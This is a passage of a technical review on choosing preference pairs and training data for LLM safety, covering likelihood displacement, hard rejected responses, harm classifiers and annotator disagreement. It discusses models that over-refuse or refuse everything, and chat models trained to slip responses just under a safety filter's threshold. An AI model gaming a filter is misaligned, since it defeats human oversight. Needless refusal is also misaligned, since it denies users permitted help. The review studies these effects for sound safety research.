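More than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. If 74.4% of the sampled responses were refusals, matching Llama's measured rate, then at most about 9% of the pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer, and about a fifth consisted of two compliant answers. Most of the training data therefore taught the model to prefer one refusal to another and gave it little information about whether to refuse.

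The reward model's choices don't appear to cause the drop in refusal, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, also reduced refusal.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal above its original level instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal fall again. The filtered set is much smaller, which could limit how much training changes the model, but its size alone would not explain why refusal rose instead of falling.

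Razin and colleagues compared this filter with adding a supervised term to the DPO loss:

total loss = DPO loss − λ × log p(preferred)

The weight λ controls the size of the added term. In the first table, this term is 0.51λ when the probability of the preferred response rises to 0.60 and 2.30λ when it falls to 0.10, so the two outcomes no longer have the same loss. The added term prevented the fall in refusal too, but filtering raised refusal more. Training on the benchmark's own human-labelled responses, which came from a variety of models, also avoided displacement.

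These experiments measured refusal only on unsafe prompts. The filtered model might also more often refuse acceptable prompts that resemble unsafe ones, as Gupta's models did after training only on harmful prompts.

### Similar responses and borderline negatives

The experiment shows that similar pairs can be dangerous, but most of its rejected responses were not harmful. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer generally had lower CHES scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers, so the filter tended to keep them. The results give no evidence that a clearly harmful rejected response causes the problem.

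A borderline request can still have very different preferred and rejected responses. If someone asks how to read their appraisals in secret, for example, one response could refuse and the other could give full instructions for opening the cabinet that holds them. Developers could therefore use borderline requests in preference training while keeping the two responses distinct.

Borderline harmful responses are more difficult, such as a rejected response that declines to help but then mentions how such locks usually open. It shares its opening and much of its content with a proper refusal, so its CHES score could be high. Filtering by similarity would then remove the examples that teach a model not to leak information in a refusal, just as similarity thresholds in retrieval remove useful hard negatives. Razin and colleagues didn't test responses of this kind. A developer using them could track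 the probability of the preferred responses during training and treat a fall as an early warning.

### Later explanations of displacement

Displacement also affects responses outside the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO on a test set and finds that the average log probability of both preferred and rejected responses falls.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) provides some evidence that when training changes the probability of one response, the probabilities of similar responses change in the same direction. After one training step on a single pair, the preferred response and its paraphrases became more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. Lowering the probability of a rejected response should therefore also lower that of a similar preferred response, although in this test the preferred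 response still became more likely.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) offers another explanation, in which displacement is a normal part of learning. Preferred responses are often among those the original model was most likely to write. If the preference reflects many different qualities, as in general instruction following, the model learns to spread its probability over a wider range of good responses, so the ones that were originally most likely, including many preferred ones, become less likely. This could explain why models often improve in general use despite displacement. It fits refusal less well, because refusing a request calls for a narrow range of responses, and spreading probability more widely could make harmful answers more likely.

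Researchers are still looking for a loss that avoids the problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the measure of distance between the model and its frozen copy, and studies when training remains stable. Such a loss could make similar pairs safer to use, but a pair of two refusals would be no more informative about when to refuse.

### Evidence in favour of hard rejected responses

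Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, reach what seems to be the opposite conclusion. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, adapts Robinson's weighting of hard negatives to language models. For each prompt, they generate 100 responses and score them with a reward model. They then choose a rejected response with probability proportional to:

exp(γ × reward score)

A hard rejected response has a high reward, close to the preferred response's. At γ = 5, the method is about 148 times as likely to choose a response as one that scores one point lower. However, γ starts at −5 and rises to 5 during training, so the method favours the worst responses at first and the hard ones only later.

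The comparison with ordinary DPO is relevant because their version of DPO used the lowest-ranked response as the rejected one when there were many responses. They fine-tuned a Llama-3-8B model on each of two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Dataset | Method | Margin | Score from a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | DPO | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| | DPO with hard sampling | 2.723 | 0.430 |
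| PKU-SafeRLHF | DPO | −5.441 | 0.417 |
| | DPO with hard sampling | −5.359 | 0.407 |

Zou and colleagues interpret a larger margin as fewer harmful answers, which they say holds if the reward of the preferred response stays fixed. Displacement breaks this condition, because the margin (the same one as in the DPO loss, without β) can widen while both responses become less likely. The margin is zero before training by definition. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it was negative after training for all 15 combinations of loss and sampling method they tried, so by this measure every model got worse.

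Direct judgements of quality give better support for hard sampling. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, rated the responses of the model trained with hard sampling better than those of ordinary DPO on 58.7% of HH-RLHF prompts and worse on 13.6%, with the rest tied. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 56.1% and 11.2%. Twenty people also rated responses to 30 questions, giving hard sampling an average of 3.93 out of 5 and DPO 3.82.

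These results suggest that moving from easy to hard rejected responses can improve overall quality, but they provide little evidence about refusal. For each metric, Zou and colleagues sampled five responses and reported the best score, which could hide a harmful answer among the other four. Their loss as first written also multiplies the rejected response's term by the number of rejected candidates, which would by itself widen the margin. The measured differences may therefore not be due only to the choice of rejected responses.

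A response with a high reward also doesn't necessarily have hidden states similar to those of the preferred response. Zou and colleagues considered it impractical to compare responses by their embeddings, so their hard responses may differ greatly from the preferred one in content. Their results don't contradict the CHES findings, but some of their hard responses could be harmless answers nearly as good as the preferred one, and therefore mislabelled as negatives.

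### Difficult pairs in general preference training

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that the most difficult pairs made models worse. They measured difficulty by training models with DPO on half of a dataset and calculating the DPO loss on the other half. After repeating this with three random splits, they ranked the pairs by average loss.

They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two general preference datasets. For every model and both datasets, training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs worked better than training on all of them. Most of the benefit came from removing the difficult pairs, since presenting the easy ones in order of difficulty made little difference. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, their full method raised the win rate by 9 to 16 points over ordinary DPO.

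One explanation is that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. In a test with three sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of the data that gave the best results when kept rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. A pair that harms a small model may therefore help a larger one, which limits how far results from small models apply to current systems.

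To check whether labelling errors caused the harm, the researchers reversed the preferences in the most difficult 40% of pairs. This didn't help, and they concluded that errors were not the main problem. But reversing all the labels only reduces errors if more than half of them were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them would leave 70% wrong. The harm was also greater on the dataset with known labelling errors, so mislabelling may still have contributed.

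A pair can be difficult in this sense without the responses being similar. If the model hasn't changed its preference for either response, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693, the same as for two identical responses. A higher loss means the model has learned to favour the rejected response, so the hardest pairs are those it ranks wrongly, and nearly identical pairs are less difficult.

Gao and colleagues didn't study refusal, so their results can't show whether difficult harmful responses would make a model less safe. But they do show that training on harder pairs can make a model worse, even without the repeated refusals in the SORRY-Bench experiment.

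### How recent models choose rejected responses

Recent model reports mostly describe pairs whose responses differ clearly. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on an open Nvidia model, describes two kinds. For harmful prompts, the rejected response is an unsafe answer, which the developers get by using jailbreaks or by prompting models directly and checking the output with a harm classifier. For safe prompts, the rejected response is an unnecessary refusal, which they get by instructing a model to refuse.

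Each pair thus contrasts refusing with answering, or safe content with unsafe content, and the data cover errors on both sides of the boundary. The pairs train a reward model, which guides reinforcement learning. A reward model only scores responses, so its training can't displace probability the way DPO does. The description of the safety data doesn't compare this choice of rejected responses with any other.

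Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a Japanese model trained with DPO. They sample four answers to each prompt and have another model, gpt-oss-120b, score them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. For safety prompts, answers are scored from 1 to 5, and they keep a pair only if the best answer scores above 3 and the worst scores at least one point lower than the best.

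This excludes pairs with equal scores, but two refusals could still form a pair if one scored 5 and the other 4. To avoid a bias towards length, Liu and colleagues also drop pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This should also remove some pairs with high CHES scores. Only 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs for the smaller model came from safety prompts. Liu and colleagues report safety scores for the finished models but don't test other ways of choosing pairs.

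*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), on a small model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili, compares two methods, but they differ in the preferred response rather than the rejected one. The developers first used refusals written by people as the preferred responses and the model's own responses as the rejected ones. They then replaced the human refusals with refusals the model wrote when instructed to refuse. The model assigned low probability to the human refusals, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. Training on the model's own refusals avoided both problems, although the report gives no figures.

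Human refusals probably differ more from the model's own responses, yet they worked worse, which complicates the advice to make pairs as distinct as possible. Razin and colleagues had good results with responses from other models, but they didn't test over-refusal, one of the problems Li and colleagues describe. Pairing a refusal in the model's own style with an answer that complies might avoid both problems. But if the model already refuses a prompt, the Bilibili method would pair two refusals unless the developers removed such cases.

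In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) choose the most harmful response as the rejected one. For each prompt, they sample 50 candidates from the model and use separate models to score them for helpfulness and harm. The preferred response is both helpful and clearly harmless, and the rejected response is the candidate with the highest harm score. If no candidate is unsafe, they reject an unhelpful one instead. If every candidate is unsafe, they drop the prompt.

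They compared this with the original pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, which also contrast safe and unsafe responses. The table shows the share of harmful responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, right after DPO and again after further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

| Model | Pairs | After DPO | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Original | 0.06% | 75.40% |
| | Selected | 0.19% | 71.28% |
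| Alpaca | Original | 66.32% | 86.79% |
| | Selected | 58.05% | 84.35% |
| Vicuna | Original | 7.56% | 48.53% |
| | Selected | 3.53% | 45.83% |

The selected pairs made Alpaca and Vicuna safer, and left Mistral about as safe as before until the further fine-tuning. Most of the gains were small compared with the safety that this fine-tuning removed.

The comparison changed the preferred response as well as the rejected one, and for most of the models tested, it also changed which model wrote the responses. The original pairs came from a version of Alpaca, so the source of the responses probably doesn't explain Alpaca's improvement. But Zhang and colleagues were mainly trying to find safe responses that were more natural and helpful, and these could explain the gain even if the choice of rejected response made no difference. They tested over-refusal only for a related supervised method, so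 the DPO models may also have become more likely to refuse in general.

Always rejecting the worst candidate also leaves less harmful answers out of the training pairs. Zou and colleagues make this criticism of ordinary DPO, and it is the main argument for including some borderline responses. Researchers could test this directly with the 50 scored candidates by keeping the preferred response fixed and varying the rejected one from mildly to extremely harmful.

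## Do harm classifiers improve when trained on cases near the boundary?

Harder training examples can change how a chat model writes as well as what it refuses, so researchers need a judge to decide whether each response is a refusal, a partial answer or a harmful one. A harm classifier outputs only a label, so researchers can compare it with the correct label and count the harmful texts it misses and the acceptable texts it labels harmful (false alarms). A classifier also can't score well by giving cautious partial answers to everything, as the FalseReject models may have done.

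Most papers on classifiers then combine the two errors into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + misses + false alarms)

Here "caught" is the number of harmful texts labelled harmful. Suppose a test has 100 harmful texts and 100 acceptable ones. Three very different classifiers would get the same score:

| Caught | Misses | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 0.80 |
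| 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 67 | 33 | 0 | 0.80 |

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) found that letting a model reason before it labels a text raises overall accuracy but lowers the share of harmful texts it catches when the operator allows very few false alarms.

### Training on texts that draw mixed answers

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built GuardReasoner, a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving its labels. They first fine-tuned versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on about 127,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They then sampled several outputs for each example and called the example hard if some outputs were correct and others wrong.

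Each hard example became a preference pair for DPO, with a correct output preferred over a wrong one. Outputs were also sampled from three more models, trained on different parts of the data, to find a wider range of hard examples. This gave about 15,000 pairs for the largest version. Examples with more wrong outputs got more weight, but the weights ran only from 0.8 to 1.2, so the hardest counted at most 1.5 times as much as the easiest.

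The table shows the average F1 score, as a percentage, for detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| With the model's own hard examples | 81.53 | 82.15 | 83.59 |
| With hard examples from all four models | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

The extra stage added 0.7 to 1.0 points. The 8B version improved on all three tasks. The 1B version got 1.4 points worse at detecting harmful prompts but 3 points better at detecting refusals.

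This comparison shows that the stage helped, but not that choosing hard examples was the reason. The researchers kept the supervised loss during DPO to prevent the model from collapsing, much like the added term that Razin and colleagues tested against likelihood displacement. The models therefore also got more supervised training. Running the same number of steps with the supervised loss alone would show how much of the gain came from this extra training, and a run with equal weights would show whether the weighting matters.

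Errors in the test labels may also affect scores by more than the gain. Three annotators rechecked a sample of GuardReasoner's apparent mistakes, and the 8B version's score on harmful prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92 with the corrected labels. This check favours GuardReasoner, because the annotators saw its explanations and rechecked only cases where it disagreed with the label. But the corrections also raised the score of GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, by 3.3 points.

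### Most of the training data are already easy

An Nvidia study, *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), found an even smaller benefit. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter classifier on WildGuardMix and had it label each training example four times. All four labels were correct for 85% of the examples. They treated examples with two or three correct labels as difficult, added extra copies of these to the training set, and fine-tuned the model again.

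F1 rose by about 0.5 points with the additional difficult examples. Classifiers trained on four different random samples of 5,000 examples had scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the gain is about as large as the effect of drawing a different sample. The model with the additional difficult examples scored 0.848, while another model, which learned to label texts both with and without written reasoning, scored 0.847 without any selection of difficult examples.

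A classifier trained on 5,000 random examples did as well as one trained on the full set (0.842 versus 0.841). The pruning theories of Sorscher and colleagues would suggest concentrating on hard examples when data are this plentiful, but the benefit was small, possibly because many of the remaining errors involve texts whose correct label is unclear. More copies of the same text can't fix those errors.

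They also tried reinforcement learning on the difficult examples with GRPO, which samples several outputs for each text and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The best run raised the score on one test by about a point but lowered the scores on all the others by one to two points, for an average loss of 1.1 points. The models trained this way also tended to miss more harm, so the researchers tried different penalties for misses and false alarms. They didn't try DPO on these examples, so the result doesn't conflict with GuardReasoner's.

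### Examples that the model always gets wrong

By the gradient argument, examples that a classifier consistently gets wrong should teach it the most. Sreedhar and colleagues left them out, along with examples it got right only once in four attempts. They describe the selection as a way to separate difficult examples from annotation noise. An invented set of 10,000 texts, 200 of them mislabelled, shows why the number of correct outputs helps:

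| Outputs that match the label | Correctly labelled texts | Mislabelled texts | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,500 | 0 | 0% |
| Some | 1,200 | 20 | 1.6% |
| None | 100 | 180 | 64% |

A good classifier disagrees with a wrong label nearly every time, so most wrong labels end up in the bottom row. Most of the useful difficult examples are in the middle row, where few labels are wrong. GuardReasoner leaves out the bottom row because a preference pair needs at least one correct output, not because of the wrong labels.

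However, the bottom row also contains the classifier's consistent errors. If it misclassifies every example of a type of jailbreak, neither method will select those examples for extra training.

In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) kept these examples but checked their labels before training. They had GLM-5.1, a large language model, relabel 1.9 million texts. Where its label differed from the original, they ran it three more times. If all three runs agreed on a new label, an expert reviewed the change, and the researchers dropped the text if the expert rejected the change. If the runs disagreed, the researchers labelled the text "Borderline", a third label similar to Qwen3Guard's "Controversial". After balancing the categories, they had about 812,000 examples.

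They trained a 4-billion-parameter classifier on this set and then had it label each example three times. They skipped the examples it always got right, used further supervised training with written reasoning on those it always got wrong, and used DPO on those with mixed results. The table gives F1 for four versions of the classifier. The average covers 17 tests, and the XSTest column covers prompts only.

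| Training | Average | XSTest | Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no reasoning | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.798 |
| Reasoning added, including for every borderline example | 0.860 | 0.936 | 0.702 |
| Then always-wrong examples | 0.864 | 0.867 | 0.818 |
| Then DPO on mixed examples | 0.878 | 0.929 | 0.846 |

Sorry-Bench consists of unsafe requests, so its score depends almost entirely on how many the classifier misses, while XSTest has both safe and unsafe prompts. Training on the always-wrong examples raised the Sorry-Bench score by almost 12 points and lowered the XSTest score by 7. The classifier seems to have become more willing to label prompts harmful, although the F1 scores can't confirm this. DPO on the mixed examples then raised both scores. The final version also scores higher than the first row on both tests, which is better evidence that the classifier learned to separate harmful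 prompts from acceptable ones.

The scores may vary considerably between training runs, though. In another version, a random half of all examples came with reasoning. Giving reasoning to every borderline example instead should have changed only about 3% of the data, yet the XSTest score rose from 0.860 to 0.936. Liu, Miao and colleagues report only one score for each version, so we can't tell whether those few examples matter a great deal or the scores vary that much between runs.

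### Examples from both sides of the boundary

GuardReasoner and the Nvidia study use hard examples from existing datasets. Other developers write or generate new ones close to the boundary. An early example concerns implicit hate speech, which avoids openly hateful words. *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2024) describes a method that compares each text with similar texts that have the opposite label, rather than with random ones. The method detected implicit hate better than earlier methods, including on datasets it hadn't been trained on. Because every text already had a label, it avoided the unlabelled positives that cause problems in retrieval, but it still relied on the labels being correct.

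*BARRED* (2026) generates training data for classifiers that enforce an organisation's own rules. It picks a label at random and has a language model write a boundary case with that label, so about half the cases fall on each side of the boundary. In one case, written for a rule about users who repeat the same message, a user asks whether adding legs to a combined bet raises the payout, then whether it lowers it. The wording barely changes, but the questions are different, so the conversation doesn't break the rule. This balance between labels should keep the learned boundary from shifting as it did when borderline negatives were added in the earlier one-dimensional example.

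*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of false alarm. Some are acceptable prompts close to a harmful request, such as those about fraud-prevention training or the clinical treatment of eating disorders. Others are ordinary prompts that the classifier flags because of an aggressive tone, unusual formatting or an innocent use of an alarming word. The training data include a separate set of harmless examples for each kind. In the chat model experiments of López-Ávila and colleagues, different acceptable examples also fixed different errors, which supports this approach.

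Close pairs can help even when there are very few examples. *SafetyPairs* (2025) describes a method that edits an unsafe image into a nearly identical safe one. It reports experiments with simple linear classifiers trained on the output of existing image models, starting with only 2 to 32 images per class. Adding the edited safe images improved accuracy on unseen images.

Two differences may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that easy examples are better when data are scarce. The image models had already learned useful features, and the new images supplemented the original examples instead of replacing them. Some of the benefit may have come from having more images.

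Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) use the same idea to block jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and other weapons. Developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content, and a language model generates training examples of each. The lists cover neighbouring subjects. For example, they allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic reported that the classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, had a refusal rate of 0.05%.

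These rates are low partly because very little real traffic comes close to the subject of chemical weapons. They don't measure how often a chemistry teacher with a legitimate question gets blocked. The successor also changed the design, so that a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a stronger one. We therefore can't attribute the lower refusal rate to better training examples alone.

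### Keeping responses away from the filter's boundary

A classifier's errors also depend on what it has to classify. If a chat model often produces responses near the classifier's boundary, even a well-trained classifier will make many mistakes. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that a common way of training chat models leads them to produce such responses.

Suppose a filter gives each response a score t, its estimated probability of harm, and blocks everything at 0.5 or above. A chat model trained only to avoid being blocked can learn to turn a response that scores 0.7 into one that scores 0.45, and its training won't push the score any lower. If the scores are accurate, 45% of responses that score 0.45 are harmful, but the filter lets every response at that score through. It also blocks every response that scores 0.55, although 45% of those are acceptable.

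To see the cost, let showing an acceptable response or blocking a harmful one be worth +1, and let either error cost 1. Showing a response is then worth 1 − 2t on average, and blocking it is worth 2t − 1. The better choice is worth:

value = |1 − 2t|

This is 0.8 at a score of 0.1 or 0.9, 0.1 at 0.45 or 0.55, and zero at the boundary. Ball and Haupt prove more generally that the value of the whole system is lowest at the threshold if showing a response never becomes more valuable as its score rises, blocking it never becomes less valuable, and the two are equally valuable at the threshold.

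Their remedy, Boundary Guidance, is to reward the chat model for responses far from the threshold:

reward = helpfulness + |t − 0.5|

Llama Guard 2 supplies t, and a separate reward model scores helpfulness. They trained four models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, and had GPT-4.1 judge the results. Blocked responses counted as completely harmless and completely unhelpful. The last column gives the share of responses to jailbreaks that the filter scored below 0.1 or above 0.9.

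| Model | Harmfulness, before and after | Change in helpfulness | Confidently scored, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 → 0.17 | +0.13 | 80% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 → 0.04 | +0.03 | 87% → 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 → 0.04 | +0.03 | 93% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 → 0.03 | −0.05 | 92% → 100% |

Harmfulness fell in all four models. Helpfulness rose significantly in the smallest Qwen model and in Gemma. The changes in the other two could be due to chance.

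Because the comparison is with the original models, it doesn't test whether training a model to escape a filter causes the drift. The filter was also already confident about most of the original models' responses. Ball and Haupt describe the full reward's results as ambiguous compared with training on the helpfulness score alone, although the boundary term by itself matched or beat the helpfulness score.

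A model can stay far from the boundary by refusing everything, because a refusal is obviously harmless. The smallest model did this when the researchers removed the helpfulness score from the reward. Its average helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40, and its helpfulness on ordinary acceptable prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Under the same reward, the 7B model kept its helpfulness with Llama Guard 2 as the filter, but its helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with ShieldGemma-2B, a smaller filter.

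The reward is also as high for a blatantly harmful response as for a clearly safe one, on the assumption that the filter will catch the harmful one. That assumption failed in another experiment, which rewarded high harm scores on responses to unsafe prompts and low scores on responses to safe prompts. Harmfulness rose in the three larger models, from 0.14 to 0.27 in the largest, because they wrote more explicit harmful responses and the filter didn't catch all of them. Helpfulness fell in all four models.

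The acceptable prompts in these experiments came from Alpaca's general instructions, and the filter was already confident about at least 99% of the responses to them. Acceptable prompts that resemble harmful ones would be a harder test. For example, a full answer to someone who has lost the key to a filing cabinet may score close to 0.5 however the model words it, and the reward would then favour a vaguer answer or a refusal.

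## How should training treat cases on which annotators disagree?

A classifier learns the boundary from labels, and annotators often disagree about the labels near it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: annotators may misunderstand the task or make careless mistakes, the policy may not settle the case, or annotators may have different values.

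Annotators could disagree for three reasons about an employee's request for help reading their appraisals without their manager finding out. An annotator in a hurry might see only a question about opening a cabinet and mark it acceptable. A more careful one might be unsure whether an appraisal belongs to the employee or the company, which the policy doesn't specify. A third might understand the policy but believe that employees have a right to read what managers write about them. Rechecking would catch the hasty mistake, and a clearer policy would settle who owns the appraisal, but the developer would still have to decide whether employees have that right.

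Real annotations contain similar cases. For the *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the US rated 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Oesterling and colleagues trained a simple set of rules to predict each person's ratings and compared them with rules learned from experts' labels. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe, but the policy was unclear about them.

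Disagreements over values are harder to isolate. Millennial raters tended to object when a chatbot responded kindly to a claim that the Earth is flat and then changed the subject, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The two groups may hold different values, or they may have read a vague instruction differently. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that these causes are often hard to separate, because clarifying a policy usually means choosing between values. They also appear to have kept 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for poor work, so some of the apparent misunderstandings may be carelessness.

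### Why doubtful labels gather near the boundary

Most doubtful labels will be near the policy's boundary, so a developer who selects borderline examples will select many with doubtful labels. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 10 and the boundary is at 5. A hasty annotator who misjudges harm by up to one point can mislabel only texts between 4 and 6. A vague policy might leave the boundary anywhere in that range, and people with different values might put it anywhere from 3 to 7, but all of them would still agree about a text at 9. Some mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or rating the user instead of the chatbot, can happen at any level of harm.

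In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix, applied them to the rest, and kept the prompts with an average harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students then labelled these prompts without seeing the original labels. The new label differed from the original for 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

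Not all of the changed labels were errors in the original data. On prompts that several students labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.55. If about half the labels were harmful, two students agreed about 78% of the time, only slightly more often than the new labels matched the old ones (72.5%). Another group of students might have changed many of the labels again. Training on the new labels still raised the average F1 score on held-out tests from 0.800 to 0.811. Ferrao and colleagues didn't relabel a sample of clear prompts for comparison, so their figures don't show how much selection raised the share of doubtful labels.

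### How many labels a close case needs

In the simplest theory of label noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. If that chance is 10%, the correct label is still the more common one for every kind of text. A classifier can therefore learn the same boundary as it would from perfect labels, but it needs more data.

Label noise does more damage near the boundary. Suppose a classifier gives a text a 0.5 probability of harm, so that each label pushes its score up or down by 0.5. If 95% of annotators would call the text harmful, the average push is 0.45 towards harmful. If only 55% would, the average push is 0.05, which is a ninth as large, and individual pushes vary more than twice as much around that average.

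Taking a majority vote over several labels for each text helps much less with close cases than with clear ones. The table shows how often the vote matches the view that most annotators hold, assuming they label independently.

| Labels per text | Annotators split 95 to 5 | Annotators split 55 to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 55% |
| 3 | 99% | 57% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 59% |
| About 270 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

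When annotators split 55/45 on a case, it takes about 270 labels to identify the majority view as reliably as a single label does for a 95/5 split. Aroyo and colleagues note that most annotation projects use three to five raters, which is little better than a coin toss for a 55/45 case.

Statisticians use two conditions to describe how disagreement between annotators slows learning. Massart's condition requires the more common label to lead by at least a fixed margin, such as 70 to 30, on every example. For a classifier of limited complexity, the gap between its error rate and the best possible one then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Tsybakov's condition allows arbitrarily small leads but limits how many examples have them. The more examples with small leads there are, the nearer the rate gets to 1/√n. With 100 times as much data, the gap would shrink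 by a factor of 100 at the faster rate and 10 at the slower one. Selecting borderline examples raises the share with small leads, which moves training towards the slower rate.

Errors on these cases also matter less by the annotators' own standards, since 45% of them agree with the wrong answer to a 55/45 case. It may therefore be better to spend the annotation budget on cases that split around 80/20. If the disagreement is about values, 270 labels will show which view is more common among the annotators but not which one the policy should adopt.

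### How much people disagree about harm

In DICES, 104 raters passed the quality check, and each rated all 350 conversations. Just over 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". The majority's label differed from the experts' on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" on 30% of all conversations, while the reverse happened on 4%. Careless mistakes would probably be less one-sided, so the experts seem to have applied a stricter standard or noticed harms that most raters missed.

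More recent studies also find substantial disagreement. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 1,761 chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Agreement on toxicity, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which uses the same scale as kappa), was between 0.33 and 0.44 among raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning. People in the same group disagreed a great deal, so a developer can't resolve disagreement just by choosing which group to ask.

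*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) studied how disagreement varies with severity. A language model rewrote each of several thousand prompts at 11 levels of harm, from 0 (benign) to 1 (clearly harmful). The researchers selected 150 of the rewritten prompts, and 100 people each rated all of them from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of these prompts asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

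This supports the idea that disagreement is concentrated near the boundary, but there is little evidence from the extremes. The target was only 1% of prompts at each end of the range, which is one or two prompts. Ratings also have less room to vary near 0 and 100, the limits of the scale. In separate statistical models, prompt content explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, and raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%.

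The choice of annotators can change many labels. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, cites a finding that changing who was on a panel altered 14% of decisions about toxicity. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that members of a targeted group and outsiders differ significantly in how toxic they find the same content. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members of the group did.

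Language models used as annotators also disagree with one another. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses about drugs and weapons, and each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses. Models also agree less with people when prompts are less clear. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts.

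### Telling ambiguous examples from mislabelled ones

Most safety datasets give only one label for each text, so developers can't see where annotators disagreed. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) look for doubtful examples by recording the probability that a model gives to each example's label after each pass through the training data. They call the average of these probabilities the example's confidence, and their standard deviation its variability. The following table uses invented numbers.

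| Example | Probability of its label over four passes | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Hard to learn | 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The model's confidence in the label of a hard-to-learn example stays low throughout training, which suggests that the label may be wrong. For an ambiguous example, its confidence fluctuates. To test whether low confidence can reveal wrong labels, Swayamdipta and colleagues reversed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles about pronouns. After retraining, the model's confidence on those examples fell sharply, and a simple detector using only confidence could separate the reversed labels from correct ones perfectly.

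This test was easy because the researchers reversed only labels that were easy for the model. Real errors near the boundary should be harder to detect. When the researchers ran the detector on the original data, 67% of the examples it flagged in WinoGrande were mislabelled or ambiguous, as were 76% of those in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. These figures combine mislabelled and ambiguous examples, so they don't measure how well the detector distinguishes the two.

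Human annotators often disagreed on the examples with low confidence. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about human agreement, so "ambiguous" here describes the model's behaviour. If people are split on a text, the model might give its label a probability of about 0.45 after every pass, and variability would then be low. Training dynamics can help developers decide which labels to recheck, but somebody still has to find out why each one is doubtful.

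The ambiguous examples were nonetheless the most useful for training. The table shows accuracy on WinoGrande and on a separate pronoun test after training on different thirds of the data.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
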